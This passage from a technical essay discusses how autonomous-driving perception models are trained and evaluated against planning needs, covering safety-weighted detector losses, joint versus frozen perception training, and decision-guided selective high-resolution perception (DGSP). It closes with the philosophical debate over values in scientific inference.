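### Detector losses for critical objects

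The same idea works one step earlier, in the detector. The weights there usually come from geometry, such as an object's distance or time to collision, so training doesn't involve a planner.

The weights matter because most annotated objects are far away. If a scene has 40 distant objects and 2 close to the car's path, and all contribute equally to the loss, the two close ones account for about 5% of it. Giving each of them a weight of 10 raises their share to 33%. Such weights would address the imbalance that Li and Yang suspected in the late training of QCraft's detector.

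Kaul and colleagues describe three approaches to training detectors. Lyssenko and colleagues adapted a pedestrian detector's loss to safety. They had also studied which pedestrians are critical by estimating how soon the car and the pedestrian could meet. Cheng and colleagues trained 3D detectors with a focus on critical zones. The third approach, EC-IoU, changes how the loss measures the fit of a box. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that the reported and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. EC-IoU gives more weight to the part of the box nearest the car.

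A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose a car 4 metres long begins 10 metres ahead, and the near half of it counts double.

| Reported position | Ordinary overlap | Overlap with the near half doubled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 to 13 m (too near) | 3/5 = 0.60 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| 11 to 15 m (too far) | 3/5 = 0.60 | 4/7 = 0.57 |

The weighted loss therefore corrects a box that is too far away more strongly than one that is too near. It also changes which position scores best when the detector is uncertain. If the car is equally likely to begin at 10 or 11 metres, reporting either position gives an average ordinary overlap of 0.80. When the weight of the near half is doubled, reporting 10 metres gives 0.86 and reporting 11 gives 0.79, so training pushes the detector towards the nearer position. The reported distance then includes a small safety margin, and an engineer who adds the usual margin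 in the planner would count part of it twice.

According to Kaul and colleagues, training with EC-IoU improved mAP, so favouring the near side doesn't have to reduce overall accuracy. But a higher mAP doesn't show whether critical errors became rarer. To find out, a developer would have to separately count the misses near the car's path, or compare the braking they would require, before and after changing the loss. The developer should also count phantoms and unnecessary stops, because the network could learn the shortcut that Liao and colleagues warned about, which is to place every object just in front of the car.

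Safety-weighted detectors still output ordinary boxes, so they work with any planner that accepts boxes. Engineers can run all the tests from the earlier sections on them, including the one that gives the planner true objects instead of detected ones. Kaul and colleagues note that these training methods target specific classes, so a developer would have to check the other classes for performance drops.

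### Training perception and planning together

Joint training goes further by using the planning error to update the perception network. Guan and colleagues describe UniAD, a 2023 system, as the turning point. It combines detection, tracking, mapping, motion prediction and occupancy prediction (which parts of the space around the car are occupied) in one network organised around the final plan. Its developers argued that perception and prediction should serve planning rather than separate goals.

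A network can learn this way because its planner is also a neural network, so small changes in its input lead to small changes in the path, and gradients can flow back into perception. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMamba*, use a typical loss, which adds up the errors of all the tasks:

$$L = L_{\text{detection}} + L_{\text{map}} + L_{\text{depth}} + L_{\text{motion}} + L_{\text{plan}}.$$

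Each term also has its own weight. The planning loss measures how far the planned path is from the recorded one, with added terms for collisions, leaving the road and driving in the wrong direction. Most of the training signal therefore comes from imitating a driver rather than from a specified penalty for each outcome.

Whether the planning loss helps or harms detection depends on the directions of the gradients. Suppose perception and planning share two features, the gradient of the detection loss is $(1, 0.2)$ and that of the planning loss is $(-0.5, 1)$. If the planning loss has weight $\lambda$, a small training step lowers the detection loss in proportion to

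$$(1, 0.2)\cdot\bigl[(1, 0.2) + \lambda(-0.5, 1)\bigr] = 1.04 - 0.3\lambda.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, detection still improves, but more slowly than if it were trained alone. Above $\lambda \approx 3.5$, detection gets worse. If the two gradients pointed in similar directions, the planning loss would make detection improve faster. Su and colleagues tuned the loss weights by trial and error so that all the losses had a similar size. This is a practical choice for stable training, and the weights do not reflect how much a missed pedestrian matters compared with an inaccurate lane marking.

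### Better near the path, worse elsewhere

DriveMamba shows how perception can change in such a system. Its decoder updates the representations of objects, lanes and the car's plan together in each layer. Su and colleagues varied the number of layers and measured detection and mapping on nuScenes, both across the whole scene and for objects and lanes within 5 metres of the car's future path. They measured driving on ten routes from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA.

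| Decoder layers | Detection mAP, all | Detection mAP, near the path | Map mAP, all | Map mAP, near the path | Driving score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 34.8 | 48.6 | 50.3 | 64.7 | 51.1 |
| 6 | 33.6 | 51.2 | 50.3 | 67.0 | 58.8 |
| 9 | 33.7 | 53.6 | 49.4 | 70.4 | 63.4 |
| 12 | 33.1 | 55.1 | 46.6 | 72.2 | 66.5 |

As decoder layers were added, overall accuracy (mAP) fell slightly, while accuracy near the path and the driving score rose. A developer who looked only at overall mAP would have chosen the smallest decoder, which drove worst. Su and colleagues suggest that the network learns perception for planning instead of general perception.

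Decision-aware training should produce this pattern, but the experiment changed the size of the network, and every row included the planning loss. A deeper decoder might improve driving simply because it has more capacity to plan. Guan and colleagues cite ThinkTwice, which found that the planning decoder's capacity can limit driving performance. The driving score also comes from only ten routes.

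Another comparison in the same paper shows that improving detection doesn't have to make planning worse. When the decoder processed objects and lanes only in order of their distance from the planned path, detection mAP was 26.0 and the average open-loop path error was 0.45 metres. Scanning the scene in horizontal and vertical order gave 33.9 mAP and an error of 0.49 metres. Combining the two orders gave the best results on both measures, with 34.8 mAP and an error of 0.44 metres.

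### Boxes that the planner can bypass

DriveMamba still outputs boxes and lanes that engineers can score in the usual way, but it is less clear what those scores indicate about the plan. Unlike the planner in a modular pipeline, DriveMamba's planning component also uses image features directly, and the boxes are a separate output from the shared representation.

Su and colleagues' experiments suggest that the plan depends only weakly on the boxes. When they gave the network the true depth of each image region, detection mAP rose from 34.8 to 42.3, but the open-loop collision rate fell only from 0.15% to 0.13%. When they removed the layer that exchanges information between the planning representation and the object and lane representations, the average path error stayed at 0.44 metres and the collision rate rose to 0.20%. In open-loop tests like these, a planner can often do well by continuing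 the car's recent motion, so the objects may matter more when the system drives the car.

If the car fails to brake for a pedestrian, a correct box around the pedestrian doesn't show that the planner used that information, and a missing box doesn't show that the information was absent. Because the planner doesn't take boxes as input, engineers can't simply insert true boxes to see whether the driving improves, or compute PKL or TIP in the standard way.

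### Freezing perception before planning

In *PerlAD*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train the perception network on detection and mapping alone, then freeze it and train the rest of the system, so the planning loss doesn't affect perception. The planner learns to choose a target speed by reinforcement learning. It tries 32 speeds for each recorded situation in a simple simulation, and training makes the speeds with higher rewards more likely. The simulation uses positions and lane lines, so it doesn't have to generate images.

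The reward includes a penalty of 50 for hitting a pedestrian, 30 for hitting a vehicle or crossing a double solid line, and 10 for hitting a traffic cone. Other terms reward progress and staying close to the recorded drive. A developer can raise the pedestrian penalty to 100 and retrain the planner. Because the detector is frozen, it will report the same objects as before, so its earlier test results remain valid however often the planner changes.

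Training only the stages after the perception network also improved driving considerably. On ten difficult routes, replacing imitation of the recorded speed with reinforcement learning raised the driving score from 32.8 to 65.0. Coordinating speed with steering and simulating how other road users react raised it to 74.0, and collisions fell from 0.74 to 0.09 per 100 metres. The first version was a weak baseline, however, because it often stayed stuck at the start.

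Freezing only partly restores the modular pipeline, because Gao and colleagues pass the planner internal representations of objects and lanes, which can contain more information than the boxes do. But the planning loss did not shape those representations, so they can contain only what the network learned for detecting objects and mapping the road. If a detector's labels don't separate a plastic bag from a rock, and it represents both the same way, a planner may be unable to tell them apart. Joint training could in principle recover that distinction.

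The Qwen Team and Huazhong University of Science and Technology make a similar choice for a much larger network in *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which builds on a language model that can process images. The training has four stages:

1. Train a new perception module that outputs boxes, occupied space and a map, with the language model and its image encoder frozen.
2. Train all three on perception and on questions about images, many of them about driving.
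3. Freeze the language model and image encoder again, and train a planner to reproduce recorded paths.
4. Improve the planner by reinforcement learning, with the other two still frozen.

The developers froze the shared network to keep its representation fixed while the planner learned and to preserve what the network had learned in the second stage. They want the same model to handle conversation in the cockpit, so a planning loss that damaged its general abilities would also make it worse at tasks outside driving.

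They call the perception module a probe because it shows how much information about the 3D scene the shared network contains. When they trained only this module in the first stage, its accuracy was limited, which they take as evidence that the original language model did not readily provide enough of this information. The planner takes the language model's internal features as input, not the module's output. A correct box therefore shows that the shared network has information about the object, but the planner may still not use it, as in DriveMamba.

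### Planning without a perception output

Some recent systems leave out perception training. In *GGDriver*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) train a general-purpose image network to produce and score 64 candidate paths. The network never learns from boxes, maps or object labels. They argue that such labels are expensive and shape the representation around what an annotator chose to mark instead of what the planner needs.

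Annotations still influence GGDriver indirectly. For the NAVSIM benchmark, its scoring part learns to predict the benchmark's own scores for collisions, staying on the road and progress, which require information about other road users and the map. GGDriver's NAVSIM score of 94.2, compared with 83.4 for UniAD, is less impressive than it looks because the system was trained on the measure that the test uses. The closed-loop results on the 220 routes of Bench2Drive allow a broader comparison.

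| System | Training of perception | Explicit scene description | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniAD | Joint, organised around planning | Objects, map, occupancy | 45.8 | 16% |
| DriveMamba, largest version | Summed perception and planning losses | Objects, map | 66.8 | 38% |
| PerlAD | Perception losses, then frozen | Objects, map | 78.7 | 57% |
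| GGDriver | Planning losses only | None | 72.2 | 45% |

The system with frozen perception has the highest score, and the one without perception labels does better than both jointly trained systems. Planning gradients in perception are therefore not necessary for a good result on this benchmark. The comparison doesn't show that they are harmful, because the systems also differ in their image networks, planners and training methods. Of the four, only PerlAD trained its planner with reinforcement learning, and its ablations suggest that this made a large difference.

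With GGDriver, an engineer can examine the candidate paths, their scores and the image regions that the network used for each path, but no output shows whether there is a pedestrian ahead. If the car drives on when it should have braked, the engineer can't tell why from its behaviour alone. In the braking example, the car would drive on with an estimated risk of 0.04 and a penalty of 100, and also with a risk of 0.004 and a penalty of 1,000, because the expected loss is 4 in both cases. In the modular system, an engineer could read the risk and the penalty separately and find out whether perception had underestimated the risk or the planner had given too little weight to a collision, whereas in GGDriver both are implicit in the score of a path.

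A probe like the one in Qwen-Drive could recover part of this. An engineer could freeze GGDriver's image network, train a small detector on its features and see which objects the detector finds. This would require the labels that the original training avoided. As with any probe, success would show only that the information is present, and failure could mean that the small detector was too weak to extract it.

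### Separating the effect of the planning gradient

The most direct question about joint training is what changes when the planning gradient reaches the perception features, and neither DriveMamba's ablations nor PerlAD's test this. DriveMamba's vary the depth and organisation of the network, and PerlAD's vary how the planner learns. A clean test would train the same network twice with the same data and losses, once with the planning gradient passing into the perception features and once with it blocked there, so that the planner still learned from those features but could not change them.

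Researchers could then compare detection over the whole scene, detection near the path and closed-loop driving. If the planning gradient works as intended, the first version should detect more objects near the path and drive better, perhaps with lower accuracy elsewhere. If only its driving improved, the shared features might have gained information that isn't in the predicted boxes. A third version with a deeper planner but no planning gradient would test whether extra capacity explains DriveMamba's results.

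If the 220 routes in the full Bench2Drive test are treated as independent, two versions with success rates around 40% would have to differ by about 13 percentage points for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing the versions route by route would make smaller differences detectable, but each version would still need several training runs because results vary by chance between runs. Both papers' ablations use ten routes, which can reveal only very large differences.

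The result would help a developer decide whether joint training is worth the extra detector testing. If perception is frozen, the developer can test the detector once and then improve the planner without repeating those tests. Any change to the planning loss in joint training can alter the detector's output, including its output for objects that this planner rarely needs because they are far from the path.

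## Letting the planner choose where to look

A developer can also leave a trained detector unchanged and use the planner, while the car is driving, to decide which parts of the camera image to process at high resolution. Processing every frame at full resolution strains the computers that fit in a car, so many systems run the detector at low resolution and repeat the work at high resolution only in selected places. They usually choose these places based on the image, for example where a detection is uncertain. But if the detector misses a pedestrian altogether at low resolution, there is no uncertain detection to follow up.

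Other systems choose where to look based on the driving situation. In *Situation-Aware Environment Perception Using a Multi-Layer Attention Map*, Henning, Müller and colleagues (2021) derived the relevant areas from the vehicle's context and cut accumulated processing time by 59%. *Perceive, Attend, and Drive* (2020) trains the selection jointly with the planner, and this joint training also changes the perception network.

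### What a closer look is worth

Cong and Luong measure the benefit of extra computation by its effect on the decision, an idea they trace to Ronald Howard's information value theory of 1966. If a detector outputs $z_c$ in a cheap mode and $z_f$ in an expensive one, the decision value of using the expensive mode is

$$V = L(\pi(z_c), s) - L(\pi(z_f), s),$$

where $\pi$ is the planner, $s$ the true scene and $L$ the loss. In the braking example, $V$ is 95 if the expensive mode finds an obstacle that the cheap one missed, −5 if it adds a phantom on a clear road, and 0 if the action stays the same.

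Negative values are common. On 850 nuScenes scenes, doubling the image resolution from 320 to 640 pixels changed a braking controller's loss in 2,893 of 34,149 frames and increased it in 47% of those. Using the higher resolution on every frame reduced the total loss by 1%, with an interval from −18% to +17%. Using it on at most one in five frames, with the best ones chosen in hindsight, would have reduced the total loss by 31%. In a smaller test with accurate object positions, 76% of the frames where the higher resolution increased the loss contained a new false positive that the controller reacted to.

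This is consistent with the classical result that information cannot hurt on average, because that result assumes a decision maker who combines all the information optimally. Here, a fixed rule receives the more resource-intensive output instead of the less intensive one. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) gives an example in which a car changes lanes when a truck brakes, without allowing for a hidden vehicle that may also be changing lanes. The car's expected loss is 0.02, but it would be zero if the car ignored the truck and stayed in its lane.

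A real system has to choose frames before it knows their value. A learned selector that picked a fifth of the frames removed about 13% of the loss on test scenes. A version that needed less compute removed 9% when its own running time was counted against it, but the uncertainty interval reached zero. Selectors trained in one city did no better than random choice in another.

### Probing with hypothetical objects

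*Check Your Blind Spots*, of which Cong and Luong are two of the five authors, selects regions within each frame and computes the selection directly from the planner. The method is called Decision-Guided Speculative Perception (DGSP). A driver who is about to change lanes checks the blind spot because a car there would change the decision, even if there is probably no car. DGSP applies the same reasoning to the whole scene:

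1. Run the detector on the whole frame at low resolution and compute the planner's action. This scene and action are the draft.
2. Insert a hypothetical object at each position on a grid and recompute the action. The positions where the action changes form the decision-sensitivity field.
3. Find the support, a set of detections sufficient to keep the current action.
4. Run the detector at high resolution on the image regions of the field and the support, and replace the draft detections there.
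5. Recompute the action, field and support, and repeat until they require no unchecked region.

For a scene $S$ and a hypothetical object $o_x$ in state $x$, the field is

$$Z(S) = \{x : \pi(S \cup \{o_x\}) \neq \pi(S)\}.$$

PKL's developers had already inserted phantoms on a grid to map which positions matter, but only to analyse recordings.

The main experiments use a controller that brakes for objects in a straight corridor extending 1.2 metres to either side of the car's centre line and 80 metres ahead. With the car at speed $v$, an object at distance $r$ with closing speed $u$ demands a deceleration of

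$$d = \max\left(\frac{v^2}{2(r - 2 - 0.4v)},\ \frac{u^2}{2(r-2)}\right),$$

capped at 9 m/s². The largest demand sets the action: the car decelerates from 1.0 m/s² and brakes hard from 3.5 m/s². The field can therefore come straight from the formula, as the positions where an object's demand would reach the next threshold. The support contains every detection whose own demand reaches the current threshold, and it is empty when the car keeps its speed.

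Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s. The draft contains a phantom pedestrian 18 metres ahead on the right edge of the corridor and misses a real cyclist 35 metres ahead on the left edge.

| Round | Objects known in the corridor | Action | An unseen object would change it | Region checked next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Phantom at 18 m, demand 4.2 | Brake hard | Nowhere | Around the phantom |
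| 2 | None | Keep speed | Up to 56 m ahead | The corridor |
| 3 | Cyclist at 35 m, demand 1.7 | Decelerate | Up to 20 m ahead | Around the cyclist |

In the first round the field is empty, because no object could make the car brake harder than it already does. The cyclist matters only after the high-resolution check removes the phantom. The third check confirms the cyclist, and the loop stops.

Few frames need three rounds in practice. The draft alone was enough for 24% to 36% of the test frames, and most of the others needed one round.

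### When the result is exact

DGSP aims to reproduce the reference action, the one the planner would choose if the detector processed the whole frame at high resolution. If the loop stops by itself, *Check Your Blind Spots* proves that it returns exactly this action under four conditions:

1. **Insertion stability.** If no object in a group would change the action on its own, the whole group doesn't change it either.
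2. **Certifying support.** Removing any detections outside the support leaves the action unchanged, even if one object from outside the field appears at the same time.
3. **Locality.** The detector finds the same objects in a cropped region, with the same boxes and states, as it would find there when processing the whole frame.
4. **Coverage.** Every object in the high-resolution scene whose state lies in the field has the centre of its box in a checked region.

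The proof compares the draft with the reference scene when the loop stops. By locality, the two match in the checked regions. The remaining draft detections lie outside the support, so removing them doesn't change the action, and the remaining reference objects lie outside the field, so adding them doesn't change it either.

The first two conditions depend only on the planner. They hold exactly for the braking controller and for planners that choose among fixed paths, scoring each by its worst object. Insertion stability fails if a planner adds up the demands of separate objects. Two unseen objects with demands of 0.6 m/s² each would then together require braking, although neither does alone.

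The second condition explains why DGSP doesn't just check the detections whose removal would change the action. If two phantom detections each justify hard braking, removing only one doesn't change the action, so this rule would check neither. The counterfactual training weights had the same weakness when two pedestrians crossed side by side.

Locality and coverage hold only approximately on real images. Cropping removes context and can cut through objects, and only 63% to 73% of the detections in crops overlapped a whole-frame detection by at least 90%. Coverage can fail because the grid is finite and the hypothetical object has one size and speed. In a test that idealised both conditions, agreement with the reference action rose to between 99.7% and 99.9%.

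### Results on recordings

The table gives the share of frames with the reference action, then the pixels the detector processed as a share of the original image. All rows use the same detector.

| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 | Argoverse-HD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft, 320 pixels on the long side | 92.7%, 4.3% | 85.3%, 2.6% | 78.8%, 3.1% |
| Draft with better distance and speed estimates | 96.5%, 4.3% | 94.7%, 2.6% | 91.4%, 3.1% |
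| Whole frame, 512 pixels | 97.7%, 10.2% | 96.4%, 6.7% | 94.5%, 7.1% |
| DGSP | 98.7%, 8.4% | 98.2%, 5.9% | 97.5%, 6.9% |
| Reference, 960 pixels | 100%, 38.4% | 100%, 23.2% | 100%, 25.3% |

DGSP reproduced the reference action on 97.5% to 98.7% of frames using 22% to 27% of the reference's pixels. This agreement rate is close to the practical limit, because shifting the image by one pixel changes the reference action on about 1% of frames.

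About two thirds of the improvement over the draft comes from learned estimates of distance and closing speed, which every system in the table except the plain draft uses. The effect of choosing where to look is clearer in the comparison with uniform downscaling to 512 pixels. Downscaling used more pixels but agreed with the reference 1.1 to 3.0 points less often. The gap was 5 to 9 points on frames that required braking, and 13 to 17 points where the draft had missed the object that most required braking.

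A braking decision can match the reference and still be wrong. If the system misses a pedestrian at both resolutions and the car drives on both times, the frame counts as a success. According to the annotations, the car should have braked in 408 separate episodes across the three datasets, and the reference system missed 113 of them entirely. On nuScenes, DGSP found only 41% of the objects that required braking but that the draft had missed, and the reference found 43%.

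DGSP missed 126 episodes, 13 more than the reference, but braked unnecessarily 129 times, compared with the reference's 203. It had the higher F1 score, which combines precision and recall and weights missed episodes and unnecessary stops equally. With the regrets from the braking example, 95 for a miss and 5 for an unnecessary stop, the extra misses would add 1,235 to the total regret and the avoided stops would subtract only 370. After the researchers tuned each system's thresholds separately, however, DGSP missed 80 episodes and the reference missed 89, with no significant difference in unnecessary braking. DGSP's higher regret in the first comparison may therefore be due more to the threshold settings than to the method.

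### Braking in closed loop

The closed-loop braking test described earlier runs in CARLA and gives 465 drives per system. It uses simpler distance and speed estimates because the learned ones came from real images.

| | Missed braking episodes per drive | Unnecessary hard braking per drive | Drives with a preventable collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole frame, 320 pixels | 0.44 | 4.25 | 7 |
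| Whole frame, 512 pixels | 0.35 | 3.90 | 8 |
| Reference, 960 pixels | 0.33 | 3.97 | 5 |
| DGSP | 0.28 | 3.07 | 2 |

DGSP braked hard needlessly significantly less often than all the others, including the reference it is meant to imitate. This is probably because it doesn't process the rest of the image at high resolution, which can produce new false detections. On the nuScenes recordings, replacing the reference's detections outside DGSP's regions with those from the draft raised the reference's braking precision from 61% to 69%. This fits Cong and Luong's finding that extra computation often makes decisions worse. There were too few collisions to tell whether DGSP and the reference differ in how often they collide. Three needless hard stops per drive would still be far too many for passengers.

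### What the probe can miss

The hypothetical object is the size of a car, 1.8 metres wide, and approaches at 3 m/s. The nearest position on the grid is 12.5 metres ahead. When the controlled car moves at 3 m/s and its current action is to keep that speed, no grid position reaches even the lowered threshold that DGSP uses as a safety margin, so the method requests no check of the road ahead. But by the controller's formula, an object 5 metres away would require braking at 2.5 m/s², and a vehicle 40 metres away closing at 15 m/s would require 3.0 m/s².

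Low resolution usually shows nearby objects well, which limits the danger. Still, the gap may help explain why, at low speeds on nuScenes, uniform downscaling to 512 pixels was slightly more faithful than DGSP (99.3% against 98.8%). A probe closing at 10 m/s raised overall agreement by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points but needed 15% to 25% more pixels.

DGSP also never deliberately checks what the planner ignores. A pedestrian standing 2 metres to the side of the car's centre line, about to step into the road, creates no demand in this controller. A high-resolution image could show which way she is facing, but the controller doesn't use that information, so DGSP doesn't deliberately look for it.

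The regions suit only the planner that produced them. For a controller that follows a curved path, regions computed for a straight path gave F1 scores 4 to 12 points lower than regions computed for the curved path. DGSP also saves less when the planner is sensitive to more of the scene. With a planner that selects among 15 paths, it needed two thirds of the reference's pixels. With a warning system based on time to collision, it agreed with the reference on 89.9% of Argoverse-HD frames, compared with 96.3% for uniform downscaling. Estimating closing speed requires several views of an object at the same scale, and selective crops provide these for fewer objects.

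### Learning relevance in advance

Probing a complicated planner at many positions takes time. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, do the probing in advance to train a small model. They run the planner of Autoware, an open-source driving system, on an empty road, then add one object and measure the average distance between the two planned paths. The model learns to predict this distance. Once trained, it takes 0.9 milliseconds per object and can produce maps of where objects would affect the planned path. Its typical error is 0.5 metres on a scale from 0 to 10.4, but it was trained on only one T-junction with no pedestrians.

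Starting from an empty road keeps two objects from hiding each other's importance, but it ignores what the car is already doing. An object can score as highly relevant even when the car is already braking hard for something nearer. DGSP's field is empty in that case.

In an example from Lusvarghi and colleagues, an approaching vehicle changes the planned path by 6.1 metres if it turns across the junction and not at all if it yields. Human annotators in an earlier dataset had marked the yielding vehicle as relevant, which Lusvarghi and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between human common sense and the planner's needs. But their planner received the vehicle's actual future path from the simulator. A car on the road doesn't have that information, so it has to keep tracking the other vehicle to detect whether it yields.

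## How judgments about harm enter the perception model

DGSP checks the regions where an object would push its controller past a braking threshold, so an engineer who changes a threshold also changes which regions the detector examines closely. Training on a decision loss has a similar but longer-lasting effect. Someone has to assign numerical penalties to collisions and needless stops before the loss can be used to compare them, and the ratio between those penalties influences which scenes the perception model learns to describe well.

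### From a penalty to a probability

In the braking example, if a hit has a loss of 100, the car should brake when the risk is above 0.05. Estimating a risk of 0.06 as 0.04 is then a harmful error, because the car doesn't brake when it should. If a hit has a loss of 1,000, the threshold is 0.005 and the same error is harmless, because the car brakes either way.

Suppose a small network can be exact about only one of two kinds of scene. The true risk is 0.06 in the first kind and 0.006 in the second.

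| | Estimate where the risk is 0.06 | Estimate where the risk is 0.006 | Regret if a hit has a loss of 100 | Regret if a hit has a loss of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model P | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0 | 1, in the second kind of scene |
| Model Q | 0.04 | 0.006 | 1, in the first kind of scene | 0 |

Training on the decision loss would favour model P under the lower penalty and model Q under the higher one. The penalty doesn't appear in either model's output, a number between 0 and 1 that an engineer would naturally read as the risk of an obstacle. Detectors have the same problem. A reported box includes a position, size, class and confidence, but not the penalties that determined how much training prioritised finding objects of that kind.

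Training weights can also bias the predicted probability. With the counterfactual weights described earlier, training settled at a crossing probability of about 3.4% for pedestrians who cross in 1% of cases. If braking has a loss of 5 and hitting a pedestrian has a loss of 250, the planner should brake only when the crossing probability is above 2%. It would therefore drive on if given the true probability, but it brakes at 3.4% because the training weights and the planner's penalty have each added caution for the same harm.

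### A comfort-first and a safety-first planner

A planner-centric score can carry a planner's priorities into perception even if nobody trains on it, because developers use scores to choose detectors and decide which errors to fix. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* illustrates this with a small experiment. A car drives at 14 m/s (50 km/h) with a stationary vehicle 50 metres ahead. Li and Yang add a second stationary vehicle, which the detector misses, and vary its distance. They compute TIP for two versions of the planner. One prioritises passenger comfort, never brakes harder than 4 m/s² and needs about 30 metres to stop. The other prioritises safety, can brake at up to 6 m/s² and needs about 20 metres.

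| Distance to the missed vehicle | Comfort-first car, if it had seen the vehicle | Safety-first car, if it had seen the vehicle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 m | Hits it anyway | Barely stops |
| 25 m | Hits it anyway | Stops |
| 30 m | Barely stops | Stops |

For the comfort-first car, TIP rates the miss at 30 metres as the worst because it causes a collision that the car could only just have avoided. At 20 or 25 metres, the car would have hit the vehicle even with perfect perception, so the miss makes less difference. By the same reasoning, the worst miss for the safety-first car should be at about 20 metres. PKL and the distance-weighted score SDE-APD rate closer misses as worse in every case.

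TIP's result is more informative for an engineer working with the comfort-first planner. But both planners drive the same type of car, so the limit of 4 m/s² is a choice in favour of the passengers. That choice moves the most serious miss from about 20 metres to 30. A developer who used the score to set priorities would work less on misses at 20 metres because the planner's braking limit is too low to stop for an obstacle at that distance.

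The ranking also depends on how the utility function penalizes a collision. If the comfort-first car detects the vehicle at 20 metres and travels 5.5 metres before its brakes take full effect, it hits the vehicle at about 9 m/s instead of 14 m/s. For an 80-year-old pedestrian in the same place, the injury model that Gamerdinger and colleagues use gives a risk of death of about 7% at 9 m/s and 30% at 14 m/s. A utility function that penalized faster impacts more heavily would still rank the miss at 30 metres first, but it would also give substantial weight to the miss at 20 metres.

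Li and Yang criticise scores with hand-made weights, such as one that weights an error by the inverse cube of its distance from the car. They say their own method infers the consequences of an error from the planner "in a completely unbiased fashion". The method avoids a second set of weights, but the planner's utility function has its own coefficients, which QCraft tuned or learned from road tests and human driving. Any bias in those coefficients passes into the score.

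A planner that compares expected utilities has to assign finite values to the worst outcomes, even where lives are at stake. If the loss for a collision were infinite, the braking threshold would be zero, and the car could never move while any risk remained. Every such planner that drives therefore uses a finite loss for a collision, whether or not anyone has written down the reason for that value.

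### Whose harm the score counts

The comfort limit benefits the people inside the car, while the risk falls partly on people outside it. In the braking example, the penalty of 5 likewise represents annoyed and delayed passengers, while the penalty of 100 mostly represents injury to someone else. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) discusses a similar conflict in decisions to detain defendants before trial. A false positive detains someone unnecessarily, a false negative puts other people at risk, and the threshold reflects how the decision-maker weighs the two groups' claims. The paper adds that detention may violate the defendant's rights, which makes it harder to measure the two errors on one scale.

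Some scores don't distinguish between the people and things that a car might hit. The safety term in QCraft's utility function, as Li and Yang describe it, measures the distance between the car's path and any "foreign object" on the road. The term would be the same for a traffic cone and a child at the same distance. The braking-based scores by Kaul and colleagues also rate a missed child the same as a missed parked car in the same place.

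That is useful for finding errors that demand a strong response, and it spares the developer from ranking victims. But this does not make the score neutral about harm. A detector whose only misses are two parked cars can get the same score as one whose only misses are two children, so a developer who chooses by the score alone treats the two detectors as equally good.

The score for phantoms can also leave out people outside the car. In one nuScenes scene, Kaul and colleagues found a phantom that lasted 19 seconds and had a False Speed Reduction of 7.2 m/s. This metric measures the speed the car itself loses, so it would be the same whether the road behind was empty or a motorcyclist was following closely.

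Other systems do weight collisions by who or what is hit. PerlAD's planner has a penalty five times as high for hitting a pedestrian as for hitting a traffic cone, but this ratio did not affect its perception network, which was frozen. If its developers had trained the two together, the ratio could have affected which misses the detector learned to avoid, and reviewers could at least have questioned a specific number. Even an explicit ratio depends on the detector to assign the right class, because hitting a pedestrian labeled as a cone incurs the cone's penalty.

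### Should scientists report probabilities and leave the rest to others?

Philosophers of science argued about a similar division of labour in the 1950s, with a scientist in the role of the perception model and a doctor or an official in the role of the planner. Many philosophers already agreed that values affect which problems scientists study. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that they also enter the reasoning:

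1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough.
3. How strong it has to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, in an ethical sense.

His example is a drug that may contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient. A scientist should demand far more evidence before accepting that it doesn't than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. The same applies to choosing a significance level in statistics. At the 5% level, a scientist accepts being wrong one time in twenty, and whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of the error.

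Richard Jeffrey disputed the first premise, arguing that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses at all. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) considers a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of active virus. The probability that the batch is safe could be high enough for a vet who wants to inoculate a pet monkey, but too low for a doctor who wants to inoculate a child. The hypothesis doesn't specify who will get the vaccine, so no single amount of evidence is right for accepting it. Using the strictest standard for everyone doesn't help, because the vet would then have to reject a batch that is good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability, and each user can combine it with the stakes of their own decision.

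Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of $p$ has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is $p$, and must have decided that the evidence for it was strong enough. The braking example gives his argument some support. A test team needs about 475 independent scenes to estimate a risk of about 0.05 with a standard error of 0.01, and about 5,000 to estimate a risk of about 0.005 with the same relative precision. The penalty for a hit determines which of these risks is near the threshold, so it affects how much testing is enough before anyone relies on the model's probabilities.

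Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities, just as they should not accept any others. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. Others were that the view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability, and that it doesn't resemble ordinary science. Physics books, for example, state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching a probability to them. He thought these difficulties might be fatal to his own proposal, but even then they wouldn't save Rudner's.

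A model that passes a well-estimated probability to the planner fits Jeffrey's view. A detector that discards every box below a fixed confidence accepts and rejects hypotheses, as Rudner's scientist does. Decision-trained models are harder to classify, because they can output a probability, as Jeffrey recommended, but the penalties for one decision have already influenced it. For example, a model trained with the doctor's penalties would give both the doctor and the vet a probability that suits only the doctor's decision.

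Unlike a vaccine laboratory, a perception model may have only one user, the planner in the same car. Jeffrey's argument then has less force as long as the planner stays the same, because there is no second user, like the vet in his example, for whom the same error would have different consequences.

### Values inside the evidence

Even a scientist who reports only probabilities has to classify the evidence first. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that the risk of error enters at this stage too. She takes the term "inductive risk" from Carl Hempel, who used it in 1965 for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours.

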